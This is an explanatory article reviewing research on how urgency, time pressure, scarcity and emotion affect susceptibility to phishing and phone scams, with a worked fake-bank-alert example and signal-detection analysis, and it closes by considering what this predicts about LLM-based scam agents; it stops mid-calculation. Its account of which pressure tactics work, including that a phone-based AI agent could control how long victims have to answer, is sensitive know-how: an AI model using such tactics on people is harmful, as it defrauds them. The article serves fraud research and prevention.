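# What research on fraud victims predicts about AI agents that use urgency

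## What is urgency in a scam, and how do researchers measure its effect?

A scam is a fraud in which the victim carries out the decisive step, such as sending the money, reading out the passcode or clicking the link. Scammers often attach a deadline or an immediate danger to the request, and consumer advice describes this pressure as a sign of fraud. Experiments and victim studies give only patchy support to the common assumption that it is also the reason scams work. The question matters more now that large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can write the messages and keep up the conversation that follows. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to a news article, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

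### A fake bank alert, from first text to payment

In a hypothetical but ordinary scam, a woman gets a text that appears to come from her bank. It says that someone has tried to spend $400 on her card and that the bank will freeze her account in 30 minutes unless she answers YES or NO. She hasn't bought anything, so she answers NO.

This is a loss-threat scam, a fraud that threatens a loss such as a frozen account or an arrest. The bank's name is an authority cue, a sign that the message comes from someone entitled to give instructions. Compliance means doing what the scammer asks, whether clicking, replying, giving data or paying. Her NO already counts as compliance because the scammer only wanted an answer.

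Next her phone rings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), the US consumer protection agency, describes this sequence from victims' reports. People who reply to the text get a call from a fake fraud department, and they believe the bank is helping them get their money back. The median reported loss was $3,000. In *False alarm, real scam* (2025), the FTC argues that a call is the best way to raise fear and urgency, and that it also keeps the victim from talking to a calmer friend or relative. This is the agency's interpretation of complaints, and nobody measured the effect of the call itself.

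She can then lose her money in two ways. She may give the caller her login and the one-time passcode that the real bank has just sent her, which lets the criminals enter the account, reset the password and wire the money out. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) links this pattern to more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses between January and November 2025. Alternatively, the caller may persuade her to move the money herself to "protect" it. The FTC found that people who think they are fixing a problem often lose all the money they can access.

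So she can comply or stop at each of five steps: answering the text, staying on the call, giving her login, reading out the passcode and transferring the money. The 30-minute deadline in the text directly applies only to the first step, and any pressure to hurry after that comes from the caller.

A couple in Alvin, Texas, lost more than $75,000 in a similar way. *How to spot a fake bank text or call* (2026), a report by the local television station KPRC 2, describes a text that asked whether they had spent $388.61 at a Target store and told them to reply YES or NO. They replied "No". According to the station, the text set no deadline.

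### Urgency cues, time pressure, scarcity and arousal

Studies of "urgency" often run together four things that can come apart.

An urgency cue is a claim in a message that there is a deadline or an immediate danger. Time pressure is a real shortage of time to decide, with or without such a claim. The woman in the example has received an urgency cue but is perhaps not under time pressure, because the deadline is false and she could spend the afternoon checking. Someone clearing an inbox in the five minutes before a meeting is under time pressure even if no email mentions a deadline.

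To test time pressure in the laboratory, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, gave one group five minutes to judge 36 emails, about eight seconds each. Another group judged the same emails at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes. A time limit doesn't always create pressure, though. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, a 2024 study, participants were allowed 120 seconds for each of 40 emails but took about ten minutes in total, or some 15 seconds an email, so few can have felt the limit.

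Researchers often blur the distinction between an actual time limit, the feeling of being short of time, and a message that states a deadline, though a finding about one need not apply to the others. Lyu, Gao and Zhang, in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, define time pressure as the stress a person feels because time is short, but then cite as evidence an earlier experiment on deadlines written into fraudulent messages.

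Scarcity is the persuasion principle that people want what is limited. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, list it among six principles that fraudsters use, alongside authority and liking, and explain that people respond to scarcity because they do not want to lose an opportunity. "Only three places left" is scarcity without a deadline, but many studies also count deadlines as scarcity. That classification fits a prize that expires tonight much better than a warning that the bank is about to freeze an account.

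Emotional arousal is the fear or excitement that the message causes. A notice that police have linked someone's name to drug smuggling can be terrifying without a deadline, while a reminder to renew a library card by Friday has a deadline but isn't frightening. Real scams tend to combine fear with a deadline. Lyu and colleagues cite a content analysis that found fear-inducing tactics in more than 60% of phishing emails, and their own example of urgent wording, a warning that an account is about to close, contains both a threat and a deadline. If an experimenter compares that email with a bland one and more people click, the experimenter can't tell whether the deadline or the threat caused the difference.

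### The kinds of fraud, and AI scam agents

Phishing messages impersonate a trustworthy sender to obtain confidential information or access. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person or a small group, with details such as a manager's name or a current project. Voice phishing is phishing by telephone. A reward scam offers a gain, such as a prize or a high return, while a loss-threat scam threatens a loss. Investment fraud persuades people to put money into a fake or misrepresented venture. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. INTERPOL (2024) asked people to use this name instead of "pig butchering", the criminals' own term, because that term stigmatises victims.

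Most of the experiments study phishing emails, but most of the money is lost to other kinds of fraud. People who filed complaints with the FBI reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, compared with $929 million to confidence and romance fraud and $797.9 million to government impersonation. Even scams that impersonate a business or an agency usually don't start with an email. Of the older adults who told the FTC they had lost $10,000 or more to such a scam in 2024, 41% first heard from the scammer by phone and 13% by email.

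An AI scam agent is an LLM-based system that contacts or converses with targets with little or no human help. In the bank-alert case, an agent could send the text and then hold the conversation, which would otherwise occupy a human caller for each victim. A criminal who has an LLM polish one email and then does all the talking is using AI but not running an agent. The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints, which SecureWorld puts at 22,364 for 2025 with losses above $893 million, is therefore not a count of agents.

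### Four ways to measure susceptibility

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to comply with a scam once it reaches them. Researchers would ideally measure it by watching real people decide whether to hand over their savings, but no ethics committee would allow that, so they use four substitute methods.

In **simulated phishing**, an employer or research team sends harmless imitation phishing emails to people's ordinary inboxes without warning and logs who clicks or enters data. People respond amid their usual work, which no laboratory reproduces. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* points out that a laboratory differs from a normal workplace even when participants do not know what the study is about. But a click does not show that someone would go on to pay. Jones and colleagues treat opening an email, clicking its link and entering personal details as rising levels of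 vulnerability, and the bank-alert scam has several more steps after those. A person who does not click may have spotted the fraud, never seen the email, or not cared about it.

The rate also depends heavily on the email used. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a study of 115 university students and staff who worked through a test inbox, the share of participants caught ranged from 30% for an email that asked for credit card details to 88% for one that seemed to come from a known sender. A figure such as "20% of staff fell for it" therefore reflects the email at least as much as the staff. To isolate the effect of urgency, researchers need to randomly assign people to versions of one email that differ only in the deadline.

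In **judgement tasks**, participants sort a mixture of scams and genuine messages. Jones and colleagues used 18 of each and asked participants to rate them from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". The method is cheap, harms nobody, and lets researchers control the time limit and the wording. It also records when participants mistake genuine messages for scams, which simulated phishing alone does not.

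This method's weakness is that people who know they are looking for scams look harder. *The design of phishing studies* told only half of its 117 participants that the study was about phishing, and that half was significantly better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) went further, requiring participants to work through nine indicators of phishing and take a quiz on them before they began sorting. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) first asked people how legitimate each email looked, but dropped the question after a pilot because it kept them from behaving naturally.

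Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, directly tested whether scores on a judgement task relate to outcomes outside the laboratory. They compared the scores with logs from participants' own computers and found no relation to the presence of malicious software, web addresses or files. The logs were a rough measure, because malicious software has many causes besides phishing.

**Stated intention.** Researchers can instead ask what people would do. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, had 150 students rate how malicious each of 40 emails looked, from 0 to 100, and then choose to keep it, trash it or seek more information. Asking for both is useful because someone may delete a scam out of boredom rather than suspicion. But the students weren't facing a frozen account or a scammer on the phone, and may have expected to stay calmer than they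 would. "Seek more information" is also ambiguous, because it would cover the woman with the bank alert ringing the number in the text and reaching the scammer.

**Surveys and reports of victims** cover real losses and the whole course of a fraud, including months of romance-baiting that no experiment could stage. But many victims never report. INTERPOL's *Words matter* argues, without giving a figure, that stigma deters them. Lyu and colleagues also cite faulty memory as a problem. For studying urgency, the worst problem is the lack of a comparison group. If nine in ten victims recall a deadline, researchers can't tell much about its effect until they know how many of the people who ignored the same scammers were also given one.

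### What d′ measures

Judgement tasks produce two numbers. The hit rate is the share of scams that a person correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that the person wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence, combines them into d′ ("d-prime"), a score for how well someone tells scams from genuine messages, separate from how suspicious they are overall:

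d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. About 80% of the area under the curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.80) is 0.84. By symmetry, z(0.20) is −0.84.

Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 scams and 100 genuine messages. Ana flags 80 of the scams and 20 of the genuine messages, so her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Ben flags 70 scams and 30 genuine messages, so his d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. His lower score means he is worse at telling scams from genuine messages. Someone who flagged both kinds equally often would score zero.

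Now Ana reads an alarming article about fraud and starts flagging anything that looks slightly odd. She catches 91 scams instead of 80, but she also flags 37 genuine messages instead of 20. Her d′ is about 1.67, almost unchanged. She now needs less evidence to call a message a scam, but she is no better at telling scams from genuine messages.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct answers |
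|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 80% |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 70% |
| Ana after the article | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.67 | 77% |

The article would appear to have helped Ana if a study counted only scams, but to have harmed her slightly if it counted all correct answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, warns against percent correct for this reason, with an example of two people who score 84% and 74% but have the same d′ of 2.0. More suspicion can go together with better discrimination. A worked example in WISE's online statistics tutorial, *Signal Detection*, has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, which gives a d′ of 1.81.

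Ana's extra false alarms would do her more harm in everyday life than in the laboratory, because scams may make up half the messages in a judgement task but far fewer of those in most inboxes. If 10 messages in 1,000 were scams, she would catch about one more of them with her new caution and wrongly flag about 168 more genuine messages. Some of those could be real fraud alerts, which are urgent for good reason, and a person who has learned to distrust every deadline may ignore them.

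Calculating d′ requires responses to genuine messages as well as scams, so researchers cannot get it from a simulated phishing campaign that records only clicks on fake emails. The formula also fails when someone flags every scam or flags no genuine messages, which happens easily with a short list of emails, and researchers then have to apply a correction. *Many phish in the 𝒞* also argues that a single d′ mixes the effects of different persuasion tactics. If d′ falls when an email carries a bank's logo, a threat and a 30-minute deadline, researchers cannot tell from d′ alone how much of the fall is due to the deadline.

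## How does time pressure affect people's judgement of a scam?

In most experiments that limited people's time, they became somewhat worse at telling scams from genuine messages. The reason is less clear. The usual explanation has three steps, which the fake bank alert can illustrate. When the woman reads that her account will freeze in 30 minutes, the deadline narrows her attention to the bank's name, the $400 and the clock. She then relies on a rule of thumb, perhaps that banks do text their customers about odd payments. Having an answer, she skips the slower check of looking up the bank's number and ringing it.

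Any of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, she might hurry without narrowing her attention, or she might never check senders, even when she has no deadline.

### Shortcuts or strong emotion

The explanation comes mostly from the heuristic-systematic model, a general theory of how people assess what others tell them. Heuristic processing is quick and uses simple cues such as a logo or a job title. Systematic processing is slow and involves reading closely and comparing the content with what one already knows. Shang and colleagues explain that people stop thinking once they are as confident as they want to be, a level known as the sufficiency threshold. Suppose the woman wants to be 90% sure before she answers, and the bank's name makes her 70% sure. She would look more closely if she had time, but with a deadline she may settle for 70%, or want to look closely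 and run out of time.

A threat complicates this, because someone whose savings are at stake should want more certainty, which would push them towards careful thought. So the model clearly predicts that a real lack of time will make people careless, but it doesn't clearly predict that a frightening deadline will. The model is popular, but there is also little evidence for it in fraud. Shang and colleagues found 17 studies of how online fraud victims process information, and only three reported data on whether the mode of processing was related to susceptibility.

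The economist George Loewenstein proposed a different account, based on visceral influences, which Langenderfer and Shimp applied to scams. These are states such as fear, greed, lust and anxiety, which cause discomfort until the person satisfies the need behind them. *Many phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2022) summarises how scammers would use them. The emotion draws the victim's attention to whatever promises relief and to whether it is available now. If the emotion is intense enough, it overrides deliberation. It also fades quickly, so the scammer needs the victim to act before it does. An urgent demand helps by adding anxiety and leaving no time to cool off.

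Both accounts involve narrowed attention. If shortcuts are the problem, the woman mistakes the text for a real one, whereas if emotion is the problem, she may half suspect a scam and answer anyway because answering stops the fear. A judgement task can detect only the mistake about whether the text is real, and participants calmly sorting emails have little to be afraid of.

Embrey and Kaivanto argue that spear phishing typically works through routine, because most employees open attachments from bosses and colleagues without thinking about it. Some scams may therefore work without rushing or frightening the victim.

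### Experiments that limited people's time

Yan and Gozu asked students either to answer at first glance or to read each email carefully. Jones and colleagues report that the careful readers identified more of the emails as fraudulent. But Yan and Gozu showed the students only phishing emails, so the careful readers may have been more suspicious of any email.

Jones and colleagues dealt with this by mixing in genuine emails. They randomly assigned their 224 participants to the five-minute limit or to no limit, and average d′ was 1.00 with the limit and 1.19 without. Someone with no bias towards either answer would get roughly 69% and 72% correct at those scores, or about one extra mistake in 36 emails under the limit. Jones and colleagues call the effect relatively small and add that a stricter limit might have a different effect. Their participants were 19 years old on average and could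 win a cash prize for accuracy, which gave them a reason to try hard that most people don't have when they clear an inbox.

Lyu and colleagues reported a drop that looks much larger. They recruited 170 people through WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and showed them 16 scenarios: four loss-threat scams, four reward scams and eight genuine counterparts. Half the participants had a time limit on each scenario. Average d′ was 1.70 with the limit and 2.49 without it.

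Those two figures, 1.70 and 2.49, are probably not comparable with the ones from Jones and colleagues, because each appears to be the sum of two d′ scores. Averaged over everyone, d′ was 0.88 for loss-threat scams and 1.22 for reward scams. These add up to 2.10, which is almost exactly the midpoint of 1.70 and 2.49. Halving the two figures gives 0.85 and 1.25, or about 66% and 73% correct. The drop would then be about twice as large as the one Jones and colleagues found, rather than four times as large.

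The time limit did harm only for loss-threat scams and made no significant difference for reward scams. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can recognise an offer of free money at a glance but need longer to assess a warning about an account. They cite an experiment by Grazioli in which people who recognised a fraudulent website had noticed fewer signs of deception than people who were fooled, apparently because they stopped looking once they had found one strong sign. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The difference may also come from the particular scenarios they wrote, since they used only four scams of each type.

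The time limits were mild. The researchers set each one by rounding up the control group's average answering time for that question, so a question that took 36.4 seconds on average got a limit of 40. Many people would have finished within that anyway. The limited group still felt more pressure, scoring 24.3 on a time-stress scale against 18.3 for the control group. But the instructions also warned them that missing answers could affect their payment. Both the deadline and this warning came from the experimenters, not the scam messages.

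More awkwardly, the paper describes its rating scale in opposite directions. Under the scoring rules, a rating of 3 or 4 means "illegal and fake", but the participants' instructions defined 4 as "credible". If both descriptions were accurate, a positive d′ would mean that people found the scams more credible than the genuine messages. That is hard to believe, so the mismatch is probably a slip in the write-up or the translation. But the direction of the main result depends on which description is right, so the study needs a replication before anyone relies on the contrast between loss-threat and reward scams.

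In an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, *The Relationship Between Social Persuasion Strategies, Phishing Features and Email Exposure Time*, Tanvir (2020) asked 136 participants, most of them students, to play a professor's assistant and sort 60 emails into ten categories, only one of which was phishing. Tanvir hid the purpose of the task from them. One group saw each email for seven seconds and the other for 15. Their average scores, calculated as hit rate minus false-alarm rate, were 0.10 and 0.21 respectively. Both groups did badly, but the group with more time scored about twice as high.

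This result may have little to do with how people think under pressure. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a person reads fewer than 30 words in seven seconds, and the emails were up to 100 words long. Many participants probably couldn't finish reading, let alone hover over a link to see its address. The result shows that people need time to collect the evidence, which is a simpler explanation than a switch from careful thought to rules of thumb.

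People who choose to look at an email for longer also tend to judge it more accurately. Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021), in *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, let 122 students look at each of 32 emails for up to 14 seconds. The students took 7.4 seconds on average, and longer viewing was associated with greater accuracy on both phishing and genuine emails, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.29. The students chose how long to look, so perhaps those who took the task seriously both looked longer and answered better. Scores for impulsivity and self-control did not predict accuracy.

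### Do hurried people skip the checks?

In a laboratory study published in 2024, *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues watched people read emails to find out whether they skip the checks under pressure. The 26 participants stood in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and had to copy details from emails into a spreadsheet. They received 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in another, with two phishing emails each time. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a wristband recorded skin changes that indicate arousal.

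The heavier workload did make people hurry. Average reading time fell from 21 seconds an email to 11, and the wristband data, which were usable for 14 people, showed more peaks of arousal. Participants hovered over links in 14% of emails when busy and 9% when not, and looked at the sender's details on phishing emails for about a second in both sessions. Eight of the 26 clicked on at least one phishing link or attachment when busy, compared with 12 when they had more time. The usual explanation predicts instead that busy people would make fewer checks and click on more phishing emails. However, the difference in clicking could be chance, and the study had too few people and phishing emails to rule out a moderate harm.

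This result may be because participants made few checks anyway. In the interviews afterwards, none of them mentioned having looked at the actual web address behind a link, and a deadline can't remove a check that people don't make. Busy people may also have ignored whatever seemed unrelated to their task. In the busy session, eight people clicked on the phishing email that looked relevant to the event, and nobody clicked on the other one. In the quieter session, five people clicked on the less relevant email too. One participant who finished early went back through the leftover messages and clicked on phishing links. Zhuo and colleagues looked for this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, so it needs testing in a new study. If it holds, a heavy workload protects people only from scams that seem unrelated to their work.

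Another finding fits the idea of limited attention better. In a doctoral thesis, Jones (2016) found that a second, verbal task, which occupies the mind without imposing a deadline, could also make people less accurate at judging emails. Yet in the 2019 experiment by Jones and colleagues, tests of working memory and of resistance to distraction did not predict how well people judged emails. A three-question test of whether people reject an intuitive but wrong answer did, though it explained only about 9% of the variation in d′ among those who took it. Errors may therefore depend less on how much information people can hold in mind than on whether they question their first impression.

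Urgent wording doesn't necessarily make people read less. CybSafe's *Why do people get phished?* reports that Vishwanath and colleagues studied people targeted by a real phishing attempt and found that urgency cues led them to process the email more. They suggest that this extra attention may have distracted people from the signs of fraud. That explanation would support the claim that a deadline narrows attention, but the finding contradicts the claim that people stop thinking when they see one.

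### Pressure at work

*Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility* (Hable, 2024) points out that most research on how context affects whether people fall for phishing took place at universities or recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Students in a laboratory don't face the time pressure that employees do when a boss is waiting for a reply.

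In *Phishing Susceptibility in Context*, Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023) studied how employees in the finance division of a large university responded to simulated phishing emails during their normal work. Susceptibility depended partly on an employee's position in the flow of knowledge through the organisation and partly on their workgroup's responsibilities, which the researchers link to how people process information. This supports the idea that circumstances matter as well as training. But the researchers did not set time limits, and employees with different responsibilities differ in more than how rushed they are, so the study can't show whether more time would have changed their responses.

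Other workplace findings are mixed. Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated phishing campaign in healthcare in which workload was related to clicking, and a study in which people under high mental load were less susceptible when the load came from judging whether messages were legitimate. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work by Lu and colleagues, who found that multitasking and a heavy memory load severely impair detection. These results are compatible if the effect depends on the task, with people who are concentrating on whether a message is genuine much better able to detect a scam than people who are concentrating on a spreadsheet.

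Employees may also click on phishing emails for reasons other than a lack of time. In a workplace study by Greene and colleagues, which CybSafe summarises, people who clicked had worried about the consequences of not clicking, such as failing to be responsive, while those who did not click had worried about downloading malicious software. An employee who fears ignoring a manager more than infecting a computer might click however long they have to decide, so a longer deadline would not help much.

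### Excitement and anger

Testing the visceral account requires an experiment that changes people's emotions rather than how much time they have. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes one. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people aged 65 to 85 and 68 people aged 30 to 40 to a laboratory task that aimed to make them excited, angry or neither. The participants then responded to misleading advertisements.

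Excitement and anger both increased people's stated intention to buy the falsely advertised products, but only when the task had succeeded in producing the emotion. This weakens the result, because people who become angry when prompted may differ from those who don't, and random assignment no longer controls for that difference. The published paper reports no significant difference in the effect between the age groups, whereas an earlier Stanford News article, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, reported the effect only for older adults.

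In that earlier account, the older adults who were excited or angry wanted the products more than the calm group did, but did not find the advertisements more credible. The visceral account predicts this result, which is hard to explain with a theory of misjudgement. It also means that d′ could miss some of the harm scammers do, since a person might become more willing to comply without becoming worse at recognising a scam.

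The experiment differs from a scam bank alert, though. The researchers did not test fear, the emotion that loss-threat scams rely on most. Nobody handed over any money, and the emotion came from the laboratory task rather than from the seller. The researchers also did not vary the time available, so the study does not show whether a deadline makes emotion more dangerous or whether waiting an hour would have helped.

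### Does a deadline in a message create time pressure?

The time limits in these experiments prevented people from taking longer, whereas a bank alert with a 30-minute deadline leaves enough time for a phone call. If such a message makes people hurry, it must do so by persuading them to use less time than they have. The experiments with time limits didn't test whether a message can do this.

Tanvir's thesis comes closest to testing real time limits and urgent wording together. It varied both the viewing time and the persuasion technique in the emails, including scarcity, which covered warnings such as a 24-hour deadline before an account is blocked. Having only seven seconds to view an email worsened people's judgement by a statistically similar amount for all five kinds of email (p = 0.57), so the thesis found no sign that real time pressure made people especially vulnerable to scarcity.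 People also distinguished phishing from genuine emails about as well when the emails used scarcity or authority (0.21) as when they used no persuasion technique (0.20).

This null result has limits. Each kind of wording appeared in only four phishing emails, and any threat was aimed at a fictitious professor rather than at the participant. More importantly, the software controlled how long each email stayed on the screen, so a deadline could not make participants stop reading early. A better test would let people take as long as they like over emails that differ only in the deadline, and record whether they stop sooner and check less. Field tests of urgent wording are closer to ordinary life, but they usually record whether people click, not how much time or thought they put into the decision.

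On the visceral account, people might hurry when they don't have to because acting at once brings relief. They might also hurry simply because they want to deal with the message before they forget. In both cases they could still stop and check, unlike someone facing a genuine time limit.

A live conversation comes much closer than an email deadline to the time pressure the experimenters imposed. A caller who asks for the passcode and waits for an answer leaves the victim only seconds to think, and can keep talking so the victim has no chance to ring the bank. Lyu and colleagues cite a simulated fraud by Dong and Qian in which people under time pressure were more willing to transfer money, so the effect may extend beyond sorting messages to the payment itself. On this evidence, an LLM that only adds deadlines to emails should gain little from the effects these experiments measured. An AI scam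 agent that speaks to victims by phone could gain more, because it can control how long they have to answer.

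## Does urgent wording make more people fall for phishing?

Urgent wording probably makes phishing slightly more effective on average, but the effect varies so much between emails that the average is a poor guide to how any one email will do. Only a few experiments have added an urgency cue to an email and changed nothing else. Most studies compared emails that also differed in their story, threat or supposed sender.

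### Experiments that added an urgency cue

In the most direct test, Wright, Marett and Thatcher (2014), in *Extending Ecommerce Deception to Phishing*, gave 224 students a code for a computer lab in a sealed envelope and had them sign an agreement to keep it private. Eight weeks later, after lectures on online risks, the students received an email from a fictitious IT employee asking for the code. One version asked for an immediate reply, another greeted the student by name, a third mentioned the student's instructor, and a plain version did none of these. About a quarter of the students sent the code. The odds of sending it were 3.19 times as high with the urgent request as with the plain one.

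The paper treats odds as if they were probabilities. If 15% of students gave up the code after the plain email, an odds ratio of 3.19 would mean that about 36% did after the urgent one, or 2.4 times as many. That would still be a large effect, but it comes from one story, about a data accident, in which a request for a quick reply sounds natural. The researchers also adjusted for how carefully each student had thought about the email, which they judged from comments the students wrote afterwards. If urgency works by making people think less carefully, this adjustment removes part of the effect. It could also distort the comparison because students who knew they had been fooled may have described their thinking differently.

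In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023) tested urgency in emails on a wider range of subjects. They asked 271 people in the UK to imagine working for a technology supplier and to say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, with six versions of each, including one that used no persuasion technique and one that asked for a reply within a limited time.

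| Subject of the email | Would respond, no technique | Would respond, urgency cue | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or leave at risk | 51.3% | 77.5% | +26.2 |
| Conference invitation | 24.4% | 38.0% | +13.6 |
| Invoice | 83.0% | 87.5% | +4.5 |
| Loss of access to an account | 36.9% | 41.0% | +4.1 |
| Survey | 46.9% | 25.1% | −21.8 |
| Average | 48.5% | 53.8% | +5.3 |

Only the differences for pay and surveys were statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, though the difference for conferences came close. Raywood-Burke and colleagues suggest that people weigh what they stand to gain or lose by replying, which varies with the subject. A deadline may be a good reason to deal with a pay problem, but on a survey it may just look odd. The result for loss of access is the most surprising, because a warning that an account is about to close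 is the standard example of urgent phishing.

In the other versions, adding a deadline lowered the average response. Emails with authority cues alone had an average response of 67.5% across the five subjects, compared with 58.6% for emails with authority cues and a deadline. Adding a deadline to emails that mentioned limited quantities lowered the average from 50.1% to 46.4%. Across all 15 pairs of emails that differed in whether they had a deadline, the deadline lowered responses by about two percentage points on average.

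Participants saw only the text of each email, without a sender's address or a link they could inspect. They also didn't have to distinguish scams from genuine messages. The experiment therefore measured how willing people were to answer an email, and a deadline might make them more willing to answer a genuine one too.

*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) gives more support to the idea that urgency works. Average susceptibility was 69.5% for emails with urgency cues and 52.9% for emails without them, the largest difference for any feature the researchers examined. However, they checked its significance with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of scores, not their averages. Emails with and without urgency cues can also differ in other ways, so the gap is not necessarily due to urgency.

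### Urgency combined with personal details

A 2020 experiment tested whether urgency cues work differently when an email contains information about the recipient. In a role-playing task, 518 people had to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Overall, urgency cues made them more likely to reply to the phishing emails and less likely to look for more information. Information about the recipient made them less likely to reply and more likely to delete the email or look into it.

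When a phishing email contained information about the recipient, adding an urgency cue made people more likely to reply and less likely to delete it or investigate. Perhaps unexpected personal details make people want to check, and an urgent request gives them a reason not to, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The paper also uses "urgency cues" and "time constraints" interchangeably, which makes its results harder to compare with studies of real time limits.

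Other evidence suggests that personal details help the scammer even without urgency. In the experiment with the secret code, greeting students by name multiplied the odds of disclosure by 2.62. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén, 2019) compared pairs of emails that were more or less closely adapted to their recipients, and the better-adapted version caught about 1.5 times as many people. But emails aimed at one individual, for example by using their name, caught 17% of people on average, the same as generic emails. These results may disagree partly because a name in the greeting is much weaker evidence of a real relationship than a reference to a project the recipient is working on.

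Wright, Marett and Thatcher's experiment tested each tactic separately, so it can't show whether urgency and personal details strengthen each other. Researchers therefore need to replicate the 2020 result in people's own inboxes, particularly now that LLMs can easily add personal details to messages.

### Threats and deadlines

Many urgent emails also threaten a loss, and researchers sometimes attribute an effect to the deadline that the threat may have caused. For *Got Phished?*, Goel, Williams and Dincelli (2017) sent 7,225 undergraduates emails that either threatened a loss or offered a gain. An email about a problem with course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of its recipients, compared with 13.3% across all the emails. A credit card scam fooled only 0.3%.

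These figures are good evidence that the story matters but poor evidence about urgency, because Goel and colleagues set out to vary the subject and whether the reader stood to lose or gain, not the deadline. Losing a place on a course matters to almost every student, and an email about it might have done just as well without a time limit. Emails about tuition assistance, another common concern among students, also did well.

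Diaz, Sherman and Joshi (2019), in *Phishing in an academic community*, found that an urgent email drew fewer clicks than two others. They sent three different emails to 450 students each at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. A threat to cancel the student's account unless they confirmed their identity within 48 hours drew clicks from 42%, compared with 45% for a fake bill and 78% for a prize linked to a campus festival. But the threat went out after the prize email, which had already led the students' events board, the IT department and the campus police to warn about phishing, so students may have been more careful by then. The three emails also differed in much more than urgency.

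In the Pakistani study, cues that mentioned a risk seemed to make people more vigilant, while urgency and authority cues made them more susceptible. If that holds elsewhere, the threat in a fake bank alert could partly cancel the effect of its deadline.

In a 2011 study of a real phishing attempt, Vishwanath and colleagues found that people who paid more attention to urgency cues were more susceptible. Their results also suggested that these cues draw people's attention. The study is often cited as evidence that urgency works, but it relied on what people remembered afterwards. Someone who answered an email has probably read it more closely than someone who deleted it, and so is more likely to remember the deadline. The researchers also didn't compare an urgent email with an otherwise identical one without the urgency.

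### Offers that run out

In large field tests, researchers have studied scarcity more often than deadlines alone. *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised test on 2,624 students in which scarcity raised responses and authority lowered them. According to Sommestad and Karlzén, the scarcity message also called for swift action, and about one in ten recipients responded to it. A message with a friendly, familiar tone had a similar response rate.

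Wright, Jensen and colleagues explain their results by how free people felt to choose. Techniques that left the decision to the recipient worked better, and techniques that invented a shared past with the sender worked worse. A limited offer leaves people free to decide, but an instruction from a manager doesn't. This explanation doesn't obviously extend to threats to freeze an account, which make readers feel they have little choice.

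A simulation at a multinational financial institution in 2017 produced the opposite ranking. The institution randomly assigned 56,365 employees to receive one of five versions of an email about a restaurant discount. The scarcity version said that places were limited and registration might close that day. Of its recipients, 7.8% clicked, compared with 12.0% for an appeal to authority and 14.6% for social proof, the claim that many colleagues had already accepted the offer. Adding scarcity to social proof lowered the rate to about 12.7%. Employees reported the three basic versions as phishing at similar rates, between 21% and 24.4%.

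The researchers suggest that staff had learned to ignore limited-time offers because they had seen so many from scammers. Some staff may also have opened the scarcity email too late. The institution counted clicks for two weeks, but the offer seemed to have expired by the next day, so anyone who opened the email then had little reason to click. A false deadline can therefore lose the scammer some victims.

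The simulation also had no plain version of the email, so although scarcity did worse than authority and social proof, it may not have done worse than no persuasion technique. The social proof version also said that the discount would end the following week, although it was not meant to use scarcity.

### Why nine emails to 62,000 people are not 62,000 observations

*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) analysed nine simulated spear phishing emails that 62,000 employees received over six weeks. The researchers rated each email for authority and urgency cues. The abstract reports that authority cues made people more likely to click but gives no result for urgency, though some later summaries say both cues raised clicking. Even a clear result for urgency would be weaker evidence than the number of employees suggests.

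Suppose that five of the nine emails had a deadline and four didn't, and that each went to about 6,900 people, of whom roughly 20% clicked. With that many recipients, chance variation among them would typically shift the difference in click rates between urgent and non-urgent emails by only about 0.3 percentage points (the standard error), so a one-point difference would look highly significant.

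But the emails also differ in their stories, senders and timing. Suppose these other differences make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from one email to the next. The standard error for the comparison is then:

10 × √(1/5 + 1/4) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

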